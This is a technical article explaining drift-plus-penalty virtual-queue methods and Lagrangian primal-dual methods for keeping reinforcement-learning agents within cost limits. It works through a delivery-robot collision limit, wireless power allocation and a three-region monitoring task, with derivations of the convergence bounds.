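# Lyapunov drift-plus-penalty methods and the safety of learning agents

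## Safety constraints on learning agents and the Lagrangian method

Drift-plus-penalty is a control method for optimizing one quantity while keeping the long-run average of another within a limit. Michael Neely and other network engineers developed it in the 2000s for problems such as running a radio network on a power budget. Researchers have since applied it to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In that setting, the limited quantity is usually some kind of harm. The standard way to limit harm in reinforcement learning is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a multiple of the harm from the agent's reward and adjusts the multiplier until the harm falls to its limit. Whether drift-plus-penalty offers any safety that the Lagrangian method lacks depends on which of the literature's several meanings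 of "safety" is used.

### A delivery robot with a collision limit

Take a robot that delivers parcels in a town, one shift a day. It earns one point of reward per parcel and incurs one unit of cost per collision. It can reach its customers through the market or by the back streets. A shift through the market delivers 12 parcels on average and causes 0.5 collisions, while a shift by the back streets delivers 8 and causes 0.1. The operator will accept 0.2 collisions per shift. (These are invented figures, but they will do for most of what follows.)

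A policy is the rule by which the robot picks its actions: for every situation, or state, it gives a probability to each available action. The usual model of such an agent is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward, and one or more costs with their limits. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Write R(π) for the reward that policy π earns on average over an episode (here, a shift), C(π) for its average cost, and b for the limit. The most common version of the problem is then:

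maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ b

The robot's best policy is to choose at random each shift, taking the market with probability 1/4. This averages 0.2 collisions and 9 parcels per shift. Taking the market more often would break the collision limit, and taking it less often would reduce deliveries. An agent without constraints never needs to randomize, but a CMDP may have no optimal policy that is deterministic, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*.

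The robot does not know any of these figures at the start. Regret measures what its ignorance costs in reward. If π* is the best policy that meets the limit and the robot uses policies π₁ to π_K in its first K shifts, then

Regret(K) = [R(π*) − R(π₁)] + … + [R(π*) − R(π_K)]

A learning algorithm is considered good if this sum grows more slowly than K, because the loss per shift then shrinks towards zero. When there are constraints, a learner can have negative regret by violating them. For example, a robot that always drives through the market delivers 12 parcels, while π* delivers 9. Efroni and colleagues therefore total the violations separately, and it matters a good deal whether a cautious shift can offset a careless one in that total.

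### Four meanings of "the constraint holds"

In the table, c_t is the cost at step t, H is the number of steps in an episode, and b is a limit whose scale depends on the row.

| The limit holds | Formula | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| on long-run average | (c₁ + … + c_T)/T tends to at most b as T grows | Over the years, collisions average no more than 0.2 a shift |
| in expectation per episode | E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ b | The expected number of collisions in a shift is at most 0.2 |
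| in every run | P(c₁ + … + c_H ≤ b) = 1 | No shift ever exceeds its quota of collisions |
| at every step | P(c_t ≤ b) = 1 for every t | The robot never hits anything |

A limit on long-run average cost allows any finite stretch of bad behaviour, since its effect on the average shrinks to zero over time, and a limit on expected cost per episode allows bad episodes if they are rare enough. Suppose one robot has a single collision in every fifth shift, and another has twenty collisions in one shift out of a hundred and none in the rest. Both average 0.2 collisions per shift, but the chance of any collision in a shift is 20% for the first and 1% for the second. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, for robots in general, limiting the probability of a collision during an episode is not equivalent to limiting expected cost.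 A limit on expected collisions can still bound that probability, because the probability of at least one collision never exceeds the expected number. Holding the expected number at 0.01 therefore keeps the probability to at most 1%, but it may make the robot far more cautious than the operator wanted.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. The agent can go left, which earns reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. Suppose the damage budget is three units. An agent that goes left with probability 3/4 at every turn does three units of damage on average, so it meets the budget in expectation. But it goes left four or more times, and so exceeds the budget, in (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, of episodes. If the budget must hold in every run, the best plan is to go left exactly three times and then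 right, which requires the agent to remember how much damage it has done.

The same spread appears in experiments. Sootla and colleagues, in *Saute RL* (2022), compared several methods on a simulated car that must reach a goal. A refined Lagrangian method had an average safety cost of 13.72 but a 99% quantile of 83, so the worst one percent of outcomes had a safety cost at least six times the average. Their own method, which aims to keep the safety cost within a limit in every run, reduced the average to 0.22 and the 99% quantile to zero, with slightly less reward.

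In ordinary speech, "safe" suggests the limits in the last two rows of the table, which are hard constraints. Someone who buys a safe delivery robot expects today's shift to go well, not just the average over many shifts. For the strictest hard constraint, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the condition h(x_t) ≤ 0 at every time t, where x_t is the state and h is a function that is positive exactly in the unsafe region. Most of the well-known algorithms, however, use expected cost per episode. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say that expected cost is popular because it is convenient, since it has the same mathematical form as expected reward and the two can be added together.

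A finished policy can satisfy a limit that the agent violated throughout training. Wachi and colleagues also classify algorithms by whether their guarantees cover training. Of the methods they list that learn by acting in the environment under an expected-cost limit, only DOPE has a guarantee that covers both training and the final policy.

### A price on collisions

The Lagrangian method drops the constraint and puts a price in its place. Its central formula is the Lagrangian,

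L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − b)

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier, the price per unit of cost. For any fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward "parcels minus λ times collisions". When OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated training tasks, in 2019, it explained the idea with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In constrained reinforcement learning the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate instead and lets the fine move.

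Primal-dual methods find the right fine by improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier in turn. In one round, the algorithm first trains the policy at the current price. It then runs the policy, measures the cost, and changes the price in proportion to the excess:

new λ = max(0, λ + α (C(π) − b))

Here α is a step size, and the maximum with zero prevents a negative price, which would reward collisions.

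The robot starts at λ = 0 with α = 8. Collisions carry no penalty at first, so the robot chooses the market, exceeds its limit by 0.3, and λ rises to 2.4. A market shift is then worth 12 − 0.5 × 2.4 = 10.8 and a back-street shift 7.76, so the robot stays in the market and λ rises again. The robot doesn't switch to the back streets until the sixth round, when λ is 12 and a back-street shift is worth 6.8 against 6 for the market. It is now below its limit, so λ falls by 0.8 a round, through 11.2 and 10.4 to 9.6, where the robot returns to the market and λ jumps back to 12. This cycle of one round in the market and three in the back streets repeats forever. Averaged over the cycle, the robot has 0.2 collisions and delivers 9 parcels, which is exactly the optimum. But none of the policies in the cycle is the optimal one, and the market policy, used in one round out of four, exceeds the limit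 by 0.3.

Real training is noisier but has the same problem. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trace violations during training to oscillation and overshoot in the standard update of the Lagrange multiplier. They use a method from control engineering to make the multiplier also respond to how far the constraint is currently exceeded and how fast that excess is changing. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), an initial multiplier that is too low permits violations early on, while one that is too high slows learning.

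Because policies can oscillate during training, the usual theorems for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture, which stores every policy from training and draws one at random for use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, warn that this guarantee holds only in expectation over the draw, and that the drawn policy may violate the limit badly. In practice people deploy the last iterate, the policy they have when training stops, which these theorems do not cover. Lu and colleagues address this by adding a quadratic penalty on violations to the Lagrangian. For problems small enough to tabulate, and for one simple class of larger ones, they prove that the final policy comes as close as desired to both the best reward and the limit. A fair test of drift-plus-penalty should therefore compare it with improved Lagrangian methods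 like this one as well as the textbook version.

### What the absence of a duality gap promises

P* is the highest reward that a policy can earn within the limit. For the robot, P* = 9. Each multiplier λ has a highest value of L that any policy can reach, and D* is the lowest of these values. D* is never below P*, because the penalty term never reduces L below the reward for a policy within the limit. The difference D* − P* is called the duality gap. For the robot, the lowest value occurs at λ = 10, where L is 12 − 10 × 0.3 = 9 for the market and 8 + 10 × 0.1 = 9 for the back streets. D* is therefore also 9, and the duality gap is zero.

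Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds for all CMDPs with bounded rewards that satisfy the Slater condition. The condition requires some policy π₀ to meet every constraint with room to spare, so that C(π₀) ≤ b − δ for some δ > 0. The result is not obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and such problems often have a gap. The proof replaces the policy with the share of (discounted) time that the agent spends on each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are both linear in these shares, and every blend of two achievable sets of shares is itself achievable, so the problem becomes linear.

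The Slater condition also bounds the optimal multiplier λ*. At λ*, the Lagrangian's value for the policy π₀ is at least R(π₀) + λ*δ and cannot exceed P*, so λ* ≤ (P* − R(π₀))/δ. In the robot example, π₀ takes the back streets and δ = 0.1, so the bound is (9 − 8)/0.1 = 10, which here equals λ*. With a limit of 0.1, the slack is zero and every multiplier from 10 upwards is optimal. With a limit of 0.05, no policy complies and the multiplier grows without bound.

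The theorem shows that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but it does not supply a policy. At the robot's optimal multiplier of 10, always driving through the market maximises the Lagrangian, as the weighted coin does, but causes two and a half times the permitted collisions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) therefore reads too much into the theorem in citing it as the reason why Lagrangian training, given unlimited data, must converge to the optimal policy. Two years after their proof, the four researchers who proved the zero gap showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) that the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier include all the optimal ones but may include others, and that multiplier methods do not in general converge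 to an optimal policy.

Paternain and colleagues note that their theorem does not provide a procedure, because computing D* means solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. A duality gap can return when policies are limited to those a neural network can represent. Their bound on this gap grows with the network's approximation error and with how far ahead the agent looks. The gap can also return when the designer knows the environment only roughly. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) analyzes a case in which a transition probability lies somewhere in a range, and the gap closes when the range shrinks to a point. The cost C(π) is an expectation throughout, so even a perfect solution would leave the individual shift unprotected.

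### A counter instead of a price

Drift-plus-penalty relies on a virtual queue, a counter that rises when a step's cost exceeds the limit, falls when the cost is below it, and never goes negative. Neely explains in *Stochastic Optimization for Markov Modulated Networks* (2009) that if the counter stays stable, the long-run average cost is within the limit.

This queue update is very close to the multiplier update above, which also accumulates the excess and stops at zero. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has fallen short, and Huang and Neely, in *Delay Reduction via Lagrange Multipliers in Stochastic Network Optimization* (2009), tie the level around which a queue settles to the Lagrange multipliers of the problem. Any difference in safety has to come from how the number is used. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*,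 compare the two methods in simulated radio networks, updating multipliers between episodes and queues at every step. A robot with a queue updated at every step could become more careful in the middle of a bad shift, while a robot with a multiplier updated between shifts would have to wait for the next one.

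## Minimising transmission power: the drift-plus-penalty method

In a wireless downlink, a base station sends data to several phones over radio channels whose quality varies from moment to moment. Data for each phone arrives at random and waits at the station until it is transmitted. A unit of power carries more data over a good channel than over a bad one, so waiting for a good channel saves power. The operator wants the lowest average power that still delivers every phone's data. Much of the early work on drift-plus-penalty concerned problems of this kind.

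Time is divided into short slots. At the start of slot t, the station observes how much data a_k(t) has arrived for each user k and how good each channel is. It then chooses its transmission powers, which determine the rate r_k(t) at which it can send to user k. Every user's data gets through if the average of r_k is at least the average of a_k. Neely (2014), in *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization*, writes y₀(t) for the penalty to minimise, here the total power in slot t, and gives each constraint the form "the average of y_k(t) is at most c_k". In the downlink, y_k(t) = a_k(t) − r_k(t) and c_k = 0. For the delivery robot, y₀ would be minus the number of parcels, y₁ the number of collisions, and c₁ the limit of 0.2, called b above.

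The station does not have the probabilities of all arrivals and channel states, so it cannot use them to calculate in advance how often to transmit over each kind of channel. The drift-plus-penalty method does not require these probabilities.

### From stable queues to low power

In 1992 Leandros Tassiulas and Anthony Ephremides studied the problem without trying to minimise power. Their paper, *Stability Properties of Constrained Queueing Systems and Scheduling Policies for Maximum Throughput*, concerns radio networks in which some transmitters cannot operate at the same time. It presents a scheduling policy, now called max-weight, that keeps the queues stable for any arrival rates at which some policy can do so. In a downlink, max-weight multiplies each user's queue length by the rate that the user's channel currently offers, and chooses the transmissions with the largest total.

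Max-weight ignores power use, so it will transmit over a bad channel if data is waiting. Neely subtracted the power used, multiplied by a weight V, from the quantity that max-weight maximises. *Energy Optimal Control for Time-Varying Wireless Networks* (2006) shows that the resulting controller can bring average power as close as desired to the minimum achievable with complete knowledge of the future, but data waits longer as power gets closer to that minimum.

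In *Resource Allocation and Cross Layer Control in Wireless Networks*, Georgiadis, Neely and Tassiulas (2006) simulated this trade-off for two users. One unit of power sends three packets over a good channel, two over a medium one and one over a bad one, and the station can serve at most one user per slot. For each user, the station multiplies the queue length by the number of packets the channel can carry and subtracts V. It serves the user with the higher result, or transmits nothing if neither result is positive. With V = 6, a user needs at least three waiting packets to be served over a good channel, four over a medium one and seven over a bad one, so the station waits for better channels while queues are short.

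With V = 0, which is plain max-weight, the station used 0.898 watts on average and had 2.5 packets waiting. With V = 50 it used 0.53 watts, close to the minimum of 0.518, but had 21 packets waiting. In a simulated network of 28 moving radios, raising V from 0 to 40 cut power per radio from 0.477 to 0.305 watts, close to the minimum of 0.303, but roughly tripled the backlog, from 89 to 264 packets.

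Delay is still the method's best-known weakness. Rashwan, Briggs and Budd (2025), in *A neural drift-plus-penalty algorithm for network power allocation and routing*, point out that a lone packet in an otherwise empty network moves at random under the basic queue-based routing rule, because no other queues direct it. In a safety problem, the queue's length measures how far the agent has exceeded its limit, rather than how many packets are waiting.

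### The virtual queue and the decision rule

The downlink has real queues. For any other constraint, such as the robot's collision limit, a virtual queue takes their place:

Q_k(t+1) = max[Q_k(t) + y_k(t) − c_k, 0]

The cost y_k(t) plays the part of arriving data and the limit c_k the part of data served. All counters start at zero. In each slot the controller observes the current events and the queues, and picks the available option that minimises

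V·y₀(t) + Q₁(t)·y₁(t) + … + Q_K(t)·y_K(t)

The controller then updates the queues and repeats the process in the next slot. While the queues are short, the V term dominates and the controller prioritises performance. As a queue lengthens, the corresponding cost gets more weight, until the controller chooses options that reduce it. The controller doesn't need forecasts or probabilities, but it must know the performance and costs of each option in the current slot.

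### A bound on average cost that holds in every run

The queue update alone yields a limit on the average cost. Because max[z, 0] is at least z, a single constraint satisfies

Q(τ+1) − Q(τ) ≥ y(τ) − c

in every slot τ. Summing from slot 0 to slot t − 1 cancels all the intermediate queue lengths and leaves Q(t) − Q(0) on the left. Since Q(0) = 0, dividing by t gives

average cost over the first t slots ≤ c + Q(t)/t

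This argument uses no expectations or probabilities, so the inequality holds in every individual run, however the environment behaves and however the controller makes its decisions. If the counter never has to stop at zero, the two sides are equal, and Q(t) is the total cost incurred beyond what the limit allowed.

For the same reason, the inequality does not by itself keep the average cost within the limit. A controller that ignored its limit of 0.25 and incurred a cost of 1 in every slot would have a queue of 0.75t, and the inequality would then guarantee only that its average cost is at most 1. This bound approaches the limit only if the queue grows more slowly than t. The decision rule must keep the queue short, and proving that it does requires assumptions about the world.

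### An agent that may act one step in four

Suppose that at each step an agent can act, which earns 1 and costs 1, or wait, which earns and costs nothing. Its average cost must not exceed 0.25, so the best it can do is act one step in four. Here y₀ is minus the reward, so the decision rule compares Q − V for acting with 0 for waiting. The agent acts when Q < V and waits when Q ≥ V. With V = 3, the first ten steps go as follows.

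| Step | Q before | Choice | Q after | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | act | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | act | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | act | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.25 | act | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.00 | wait | 2.75 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 2.75 | act | 3.50 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 3.50 | wait | 3.25 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 3.25 | wait | 3.00 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 3.00 | wait | 2.75 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.75 | act | 3.50 | 0.60 |

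The agent acts four times in a row. From step 6 onwards it acts once in every four steps, and the queue moves between 2.75 and 3.5 forever. After 100 steps it has acted 28 times, three over the limit.

With V = 100 the pattern is the same, but the opening burst lasts 134 steps, during which the agent incurs four times the permitted cost. Its queue then stays between 99.75 and 100.5. The average cost is about 0.35 after 1,000 steps and about 0.26 after 10,000. It approaches 0.25 only because the excess of about 100 actions is spread over more steps. The agent never makes up for that excess, which would require the queue to drain to zero.

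In this example both agents end up acting one step in four, so the larger V adds reward only through the violations at the start. A larger V helps in the long run when some opportunities are better than others. Suppose a coin toss before each step determines whether acting would earn 1 or 2. The best policy within the limit acts on half of the 2s, never on a 1, and earns 0.5 a step. With V = 0.1 the agent acts whenever its queue has drained to zero, whatever the reward, and earns 0.375 a step. With V = 3 its queue settles near 6, where the agent acts only on 2s and earns almost 0.5 a step. But it exceeds its limit by about six actions to reach that level, compared with less than one for V = 0.1.

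### The proof and the trade-off in V

The general proof uses the Lyapunov function L(t) = ½[Q₁(t)² + … + Q_K(t)²], which is zero when all the queues are empty and large when any of them is long. The drift, Δ(t) = L(t+1) − L(t), is its change over one slot. Squaring the queue update, and using the fact that max[z, 0]² is at most z², gives

Q_k(t+1)² ≤ Q_k(t)² + (y_k(t) − c_k)² + 2Q_k(t)(y_k(t) − c_k)

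Adding this up over the queues, halving it and adding V·y₀(t) to both sides gives

Δ(t) + V·y₀(t) ≤ B(t) + V·y₀(t) + Σ Q_k(t)(y_k(t) − c_k)

where B(t) is half the sum of the squares (y_k(t) − c_k)². The left side is the drift plus the weighted penalty, which gives the method its name. The decision rule minimises the right side, apart from B(t), which the proof bounds by a constant.

Now imagine a rival controller that knows all the probabilities. In each slot it looks only at the current events, perhaps tosses a coin, and chooses so that its expected penalty equals the optimum y₀* and each expected cost is at most c_k. If drift-plus-penalty made the rival's choice in some slot, the part of the right side that it minimises would be no smaller. The rival ignores the queues, and the current events are independent of the past, so the expected value of Q_k(t) times the rival's excess cost is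 the product of a nonnegative number and one that is at most zero. These terms can therefore only help, and what remains is

E[Δ(t)] + V·E[y₀(t)] ≤ B + V·y₀*

where B is an upper bound on the expected value of B(t). Summing over the first t slots turns the drifts into L(t) − L(0), which is never negative because L(0) = 0. Dividing by Vt then gives

average expected penalty over the first t slots ≤ y₀* + B/V

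So the performance gap is at most of order 1/V from the first slot onwards, and only the constraints take time to be met.

To bound the queues, suppose that some policy satisfies the Slater condition with slack δ. Comparing the controller with that policy instead adds −δ times the expected total queue to the right side, and rearranging gives an average queue of at most (B + V·G)/δ, where G is the largest possible difference in penalty between the two. For the power problem, Georgiadis and colleagues give this bound with the maximum transmission power as G. The queue bound grows linearly with V, while the performance gap shrinks in proportion to 1/V.

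These two facts determine how long the method takes. To come within ε of the best performance, a designer sets V = 1/ε. The queue is then of order 1/ε, so the possible violation Q(t)/t falls to ε only when t is of order 1/ε², and making ε ten times smaller makes the method take a hundred times as long.

### Convergence without the Slater condition

The Slater condition fails in some ordinary problems. Requiring an average to equal c exactly, for instance, amounts to one limit from above and one from below, and no policy can satisfy both with room to spare. The condition also fails for the delivery robot under a limit of 0.1 collisions. Neely proved in 2014 that drift-plus-penalty still converges in a time of order 1/ε² if the problem has a Lagrange multiplier λ*. With one constraint, this means a price such that

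y₀ + λ*·y ≥ y₀* + λ*·c

for every achievable pair of average penalty y₀ and average cost y. The robot has such a price even under the limit of 0.1, namely 10.

The condition implies that a controller can beat the optimal penalty only by violating the constraint, and by at most λ* times its average violation. By the inequality derived from the queue update, that is at most λ*·E[Q(t)]/t. The summed drift bound, if one keeps the term L(t), limits E[Q(t)²]/(2t) to B plus V times the amount by which the controller beats the optimum. Combining the two gives a quadratic inequality in E[Q(t)], and solving it gives

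E[Q(t)] ≤ Vλ* + √(V²λ*² + 2Bt)

With V = 1/ε, the average violation from time 1/ε² onwards is therefore at most ε(λ* + √(λ*² + 2B)). This bound increases with λ*, the performance gained per unit of extra cost, so it allows more harmful behaviour before the queue takes effect when that behaviour improves performance more. An agent's largest early violations are therefore likely to be of the limits it gains most from breaking.

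A controller that starts without knowing the relevant probabilities needs some time to converge. Neely (2014), in *Energy-Aware Wireless Scheduling with Near Optimal Backlog and Convergence Time Tradeoffs*, imagines one that wastes some power in slot 0 and is then given all the probabilities. Even if it behaves ideally from then on, its average waste takes a time of order 1/ε to fall to ε. Neely also constructs a radio link on which every algorithm needs at least that long. The channel can carry one, two or three packets, and depending on the unknown probabilities, a two-packet slot is either the best that will ever occur or the worst. Either transmitting or staying silent in such a slot at the start may therefore be a mistake. For a single link of this general kind, with a finite number of channel states, drift-plus-penalty comes close to the lower bound, with a convergence time of order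 log(1/ε)/ε.

Except for the inequality that holds in every run, these results concern expected averages, so individual runs can still be bad. *A Probabilistic Sample Path Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty Algorithm* (Wei, Yu and Neely, 2015) gives a guarantee for single runs. If costs are bounded and the Slater condition holds, then with a probability as close to 1 as desired, a run's averages come within order ε of the optimum and of the limits in a time of about 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee still covers only averages over the run, so it permits an opening burst like the one in the example.

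### The queue as a scaled multiplier

Dividing the decision rule by V shows that the controller minimises y₀ + (Q/V)·y. Apart from a constant, this is the Lagrangian with the multiplier λ = Q/V. Dividing the queue update by V gives

new Q/V = max[Q/V + (1/V)(y − c), 0]

which is the multiplier update of the Lagrangian method with step size α = 1/V. Neely notes that, in problems without random events, drift-plus-penalty with weight V is similar to the dual subgradient method, a standard procedure in optimization for finding multipliers, with this step size.

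The delivery robot with α = 8 was therefore already following drift-plus-penalty with V = 1/8, except that it used average rather than actual collisions. Its multiplier of 12 after five rounds in the market corresponds to a queue of 1.5, which is its total excess of collisions. With α = 0.8 (V = 1.25), it would stay in the market for 42 rounds and accumulate 12.6 excess collisions before first trying the back streets. A smaller step size makes the multiplier steadier, but the multiplier also takes longer to grow large enough to change the robot's route.

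For the agent that acts or waits, the optimal multiplier λ* is 1, because acting earns 1 per unit of cost. With V = 3, Q/V eventually stays between 0.92 and 1.17, and with V = 100 between 0.9975 and 1.005. *Delay Reduction via Lagrange Multipliers in Stochastic Network Optimization* proves more generally that the queue spends most of its time within a distance of order log V from Vλ* when the controller chooses from a finite set of options and the optimal multiplier is unique and positive. Under these conditions, the probability of a larger deviation falls exponentially with its size. With a continuous range of options, the typical distance can be larger, of order √V·log V.

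One of the paper's examples is a queue that receives a packet in half of all slots, where serving at rate μ takes power e^μ − 1. If the operator can use any rate, a constant 0.5 keeps the queue stable with the least power, and the queue stays near 1.65V. If the only rates are 0, ¼, ¾ and 1, the queue settles near 1.67V, where ¼ and ¾ give the same value of the drift-plus-penalty expression. Small changes in the queue around that level make the controller switch between the two rates, using each about half the time. As with the robot's two routes, the individual choices never converge and only their average is optimal.

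When events are random, the ordinary dual subgradient method weights all possible events by their probabilities before each update of the dual variables. Drift-plus-penalty can run without the probabilities because it responds only to the event that has occurred, and the queue averages over events as they arrive.

The opening violations happen because the queue starts at zero and has to grow until it reflects the multiplier. If the agent with V = 100 started with Q(0) = 100, it would wait once, act once and then act every fourth step. Its average cost could exceed the limit by at most [Q(t) − Q(0)]/t, which is never more than 0.5/t. Huang and Neely use this idea to reduce delay in networks. They fill the queue in advance with imaginary data to a little below Vλ*, which reduces the real backlog from order V to order log²V but drops a small fraction of packets. If they don't know λ*, they first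 run the ordinary algorithm until its queue settles. For a limit on harm, such a trial run would help only where the harm does no damage, such as in a simulator.

### The assumptions

The table lists what the basic proof requires beyond the queue update.

| Assumption | Its role in the proof |
|---|---|
| Events are independent from slot to slot and always have the same probabilities | The rival's expected excess cost stays at or below zero whatever the current queue is |
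| The costs have bounded second moments, and the penalty a bounded first moment | The constant B is finite, so rare but enormous costs cannot ruin the bound |
| The problem is feasible | A rival that meets all the limits exists |
| The controller minimises the decision expression exactly, or to within a fixed amount C | It does at least as well as the rival in each slot; an error of C raises the performance gap to (B + C)/V |

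The independence assumption is stronger than necessary. Georgiadis and colleagues allow the probabilities of arrivals and channel states to depend on recent history, provided that their long-run frequencies converge. But the controller's choices must not affect which events and options come next. The proof therefore does not cover systems whose state depends on past actions, as in most of reinforcement learning. AI agents in open-ended use also fit the other assumptions poorly.

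If the problem is infeasible, the queue grows without limit. For example, if an agent cannot get its average cost below 0.3 and the limit is 0.25, its queue grows by at least 0.05 a step on average. Steady growth is therefore a useful warning, but it can mean either that the limit is impossible to meet or that the controller is failing to meet it.

The method tolerates some kinds of error in the decision rule. To shorten delays, Rashwan and colleagues replace the queue lengths in the rule with values learned by a neural network. They prove that if these values always stay within a fixed distance of the true queue lengths, the radio network remains stable and the penalty approaches its optimum as V grows. One version of their system enforces this limit through the design of the neural network's last layer. However, the theorem assumes that the decision problem is solved exactly in each slot,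 and their system allocates power with a second neural network that only approximates the solution.

In some systems the queue has a fixed upper bound that doesn't depend on any statistical assumptions. Georgiadis and colleagues describe a station that maximises the data it delivers within an average power budget and may refuse new data. It admits data for a user only while that user's queue is no longer than V, so the data queues cannot grow much beyond V. A virtual queue records power used above the budget. Once that queue is long enough, no transmission is worth the power it uses, and the station stops transmitting until the virtual queue has shortened. The energy used in any T consecutive slots is therefore at most the budget for those slots plus a constant that grows with V, however the channels behave.

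The same guarantee holds for the agent that acts or waits. It never acts once Q has reached V, so Q cannot exceed V + 0.75. In any T consecutive steps, the agent therefore acts at most 0.25T + V + 0.75 times. These bounds hold even if the reward for acting changes unpredictably, as long as it never exceeds 1. Huang and Neely prove a similar result for any system with a single queue. Once the queue enters a certain range, it never leaves, whatever order the events come in. The upper end of that range is finite only if, for every possible event, the controller has an option that keeps the cost within its limit.

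## A monitoring task that no fixed multiplier solves

The basic drift-plus-penalty proof does not cover tasks in which an agent's next options depend on where it is now. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues devised a small task of this kind in which an agent fails with fixed multipliers but succeeds if it keeps updating them.

The task has three states, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent must go to R₁ or R₂. In either of these regions it can stay or return to R₀, but it cannot pass directly from one to the other. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible at R₀. (As a limit on cost, this means that it may be absent from each region in at most two thirds of all steps.)

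In one optimal policy, the agent tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between the two available moves. It then spends a third of its time in each state. No agent can spend more time at R₀ and still meet the limits, because they require two thirds of its time for R₁ and R₂ together. An agent without memory has to randomise, because if it always made the same move from R₀ it would visit only one region.

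### The policy that each pair of multipliers produces

The Lagrangian method turns the two requirements into bonuses. A step in R₀ earns 1, a step in R₁ earns λ₁ and a step in R₂ earns λ₂. The Lagrangian also subtracts a constant (λ₁ + λ₂)/3 from every step, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. Ignoring that constant, staying in R₁ earns λ₁ per step and alternating between R₀ and R₁ earns (1 + λ₁)/2, so alternating is better when λ₁ is below 1 and staying is better when it is above 1.

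| Multipliers | Best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Alternate between R₀ and the region with the higher multiplier | Half the time at R₀, none in the other region |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | No time in R₂ |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R₂ | No time in R₁ |
| One equal to 1, the other below 1 | Any policy that keeps to R₀ and the region with multiplier 1 | No time in the other region |
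| Equal and above 1 | Stay in either region | No time in the other region |
| Both equal to 1 | Every policy | Anything |

If the multipliers are equal and below 1, the agent may divide its trips between the other two regions, but it still spends half its time at R₀, which leaves too little for them. If the multipliers are equal and above 1, the agent may choose one of the two regions by coin toss at the start and stay there. Each then gets half the agent's time in expectation, but in any single run the agent stays in one and never visits the other.

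Only λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 is compatible with the coin-tossing policy, and at those values every step earns the same reward. An agent that never leaves R₁ therefore earns as much as the optimal policy, so a learning algorithm cannot use the reward to choose between policies.

This is consistent with a zero duality gap. The Lagrangian's maximum over policies is 1/2 when both multipliers are zero, 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 when both are 1, and more than 1/3 for every other pair. D* is therefore 1/3, which equals P*, the share of time that the coin-tossing agent spends at R₀. But every policy reaches 1/3 at the optimal multipliers, so the multipliers do not identify the right policy.

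The delivery robot had a milder version of this problem, since its two routes and all mixtures of them tied at a multiplier of 10. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. Fixed multipliers always have a deterministic optimal policy, so if every solution to the constrained problem is random, at least one deterministic policy that doesn't solve it must tie with the solutions at the optimal multipliers.

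In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the optimal multipliers alone will produce the optimal policy. They make an exception for limits near the highest or lowest achievable value, where one reward dominates. For limits in between, they trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a threshold. Within a single training run, the policy swung between walking normally and lying on the ground, although the average over several runs looked stable.

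### Updating the multipliers in deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multipliers part of the agent's state. During training, the designer samples many values of the multipliers and trains a single policy, which receives them as inputs, to maximise the Lagrangian for each value. In deployment the policy's parameters stay fixed, but the multipliers start at zero and change after every epoch of T₀ steps:

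new λ_i = max[λ_i − (η/T₀) · Σ(r_i − c_i), 0]

The sum runs over the steps of the epoch, r_i is 1 when the agent is in region i and 0 otherwise, c_i is the required share of time, and η is the step size.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the policy in use maximises the Lagrangian at the current multipliers, and adds three conditions. Some policy must exceed every requirement by a margin (the Slater condition). The differences |r_i − c_i| must not exceed some constant B. And the average of r_i over an epoch must be an unbiased estimate of the long-run average under the current policy. The theorem then gives two guarantees:

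- With probability 1, the long-run average of each r_i is at least c_i.
- The expected long-run reward is at least P* − ηB²/2.

The first guarantee covers individual runs, not just their expectation, but it still allows any finite period of neglect. The second guarantee uses the same argument as the drift-plus-penalty bound, and with η = 1/V the gap again shrinks in proportion to 1/V. With several constraints, the proof works only if B bounds the length of the vector of all the differences, not just each one. The theorem can cover environments where actions affect later states because this agent follows the policy that is best in the long run at the current multipliers, whereas drift-plus-penalty chooses the best action for the current slot.

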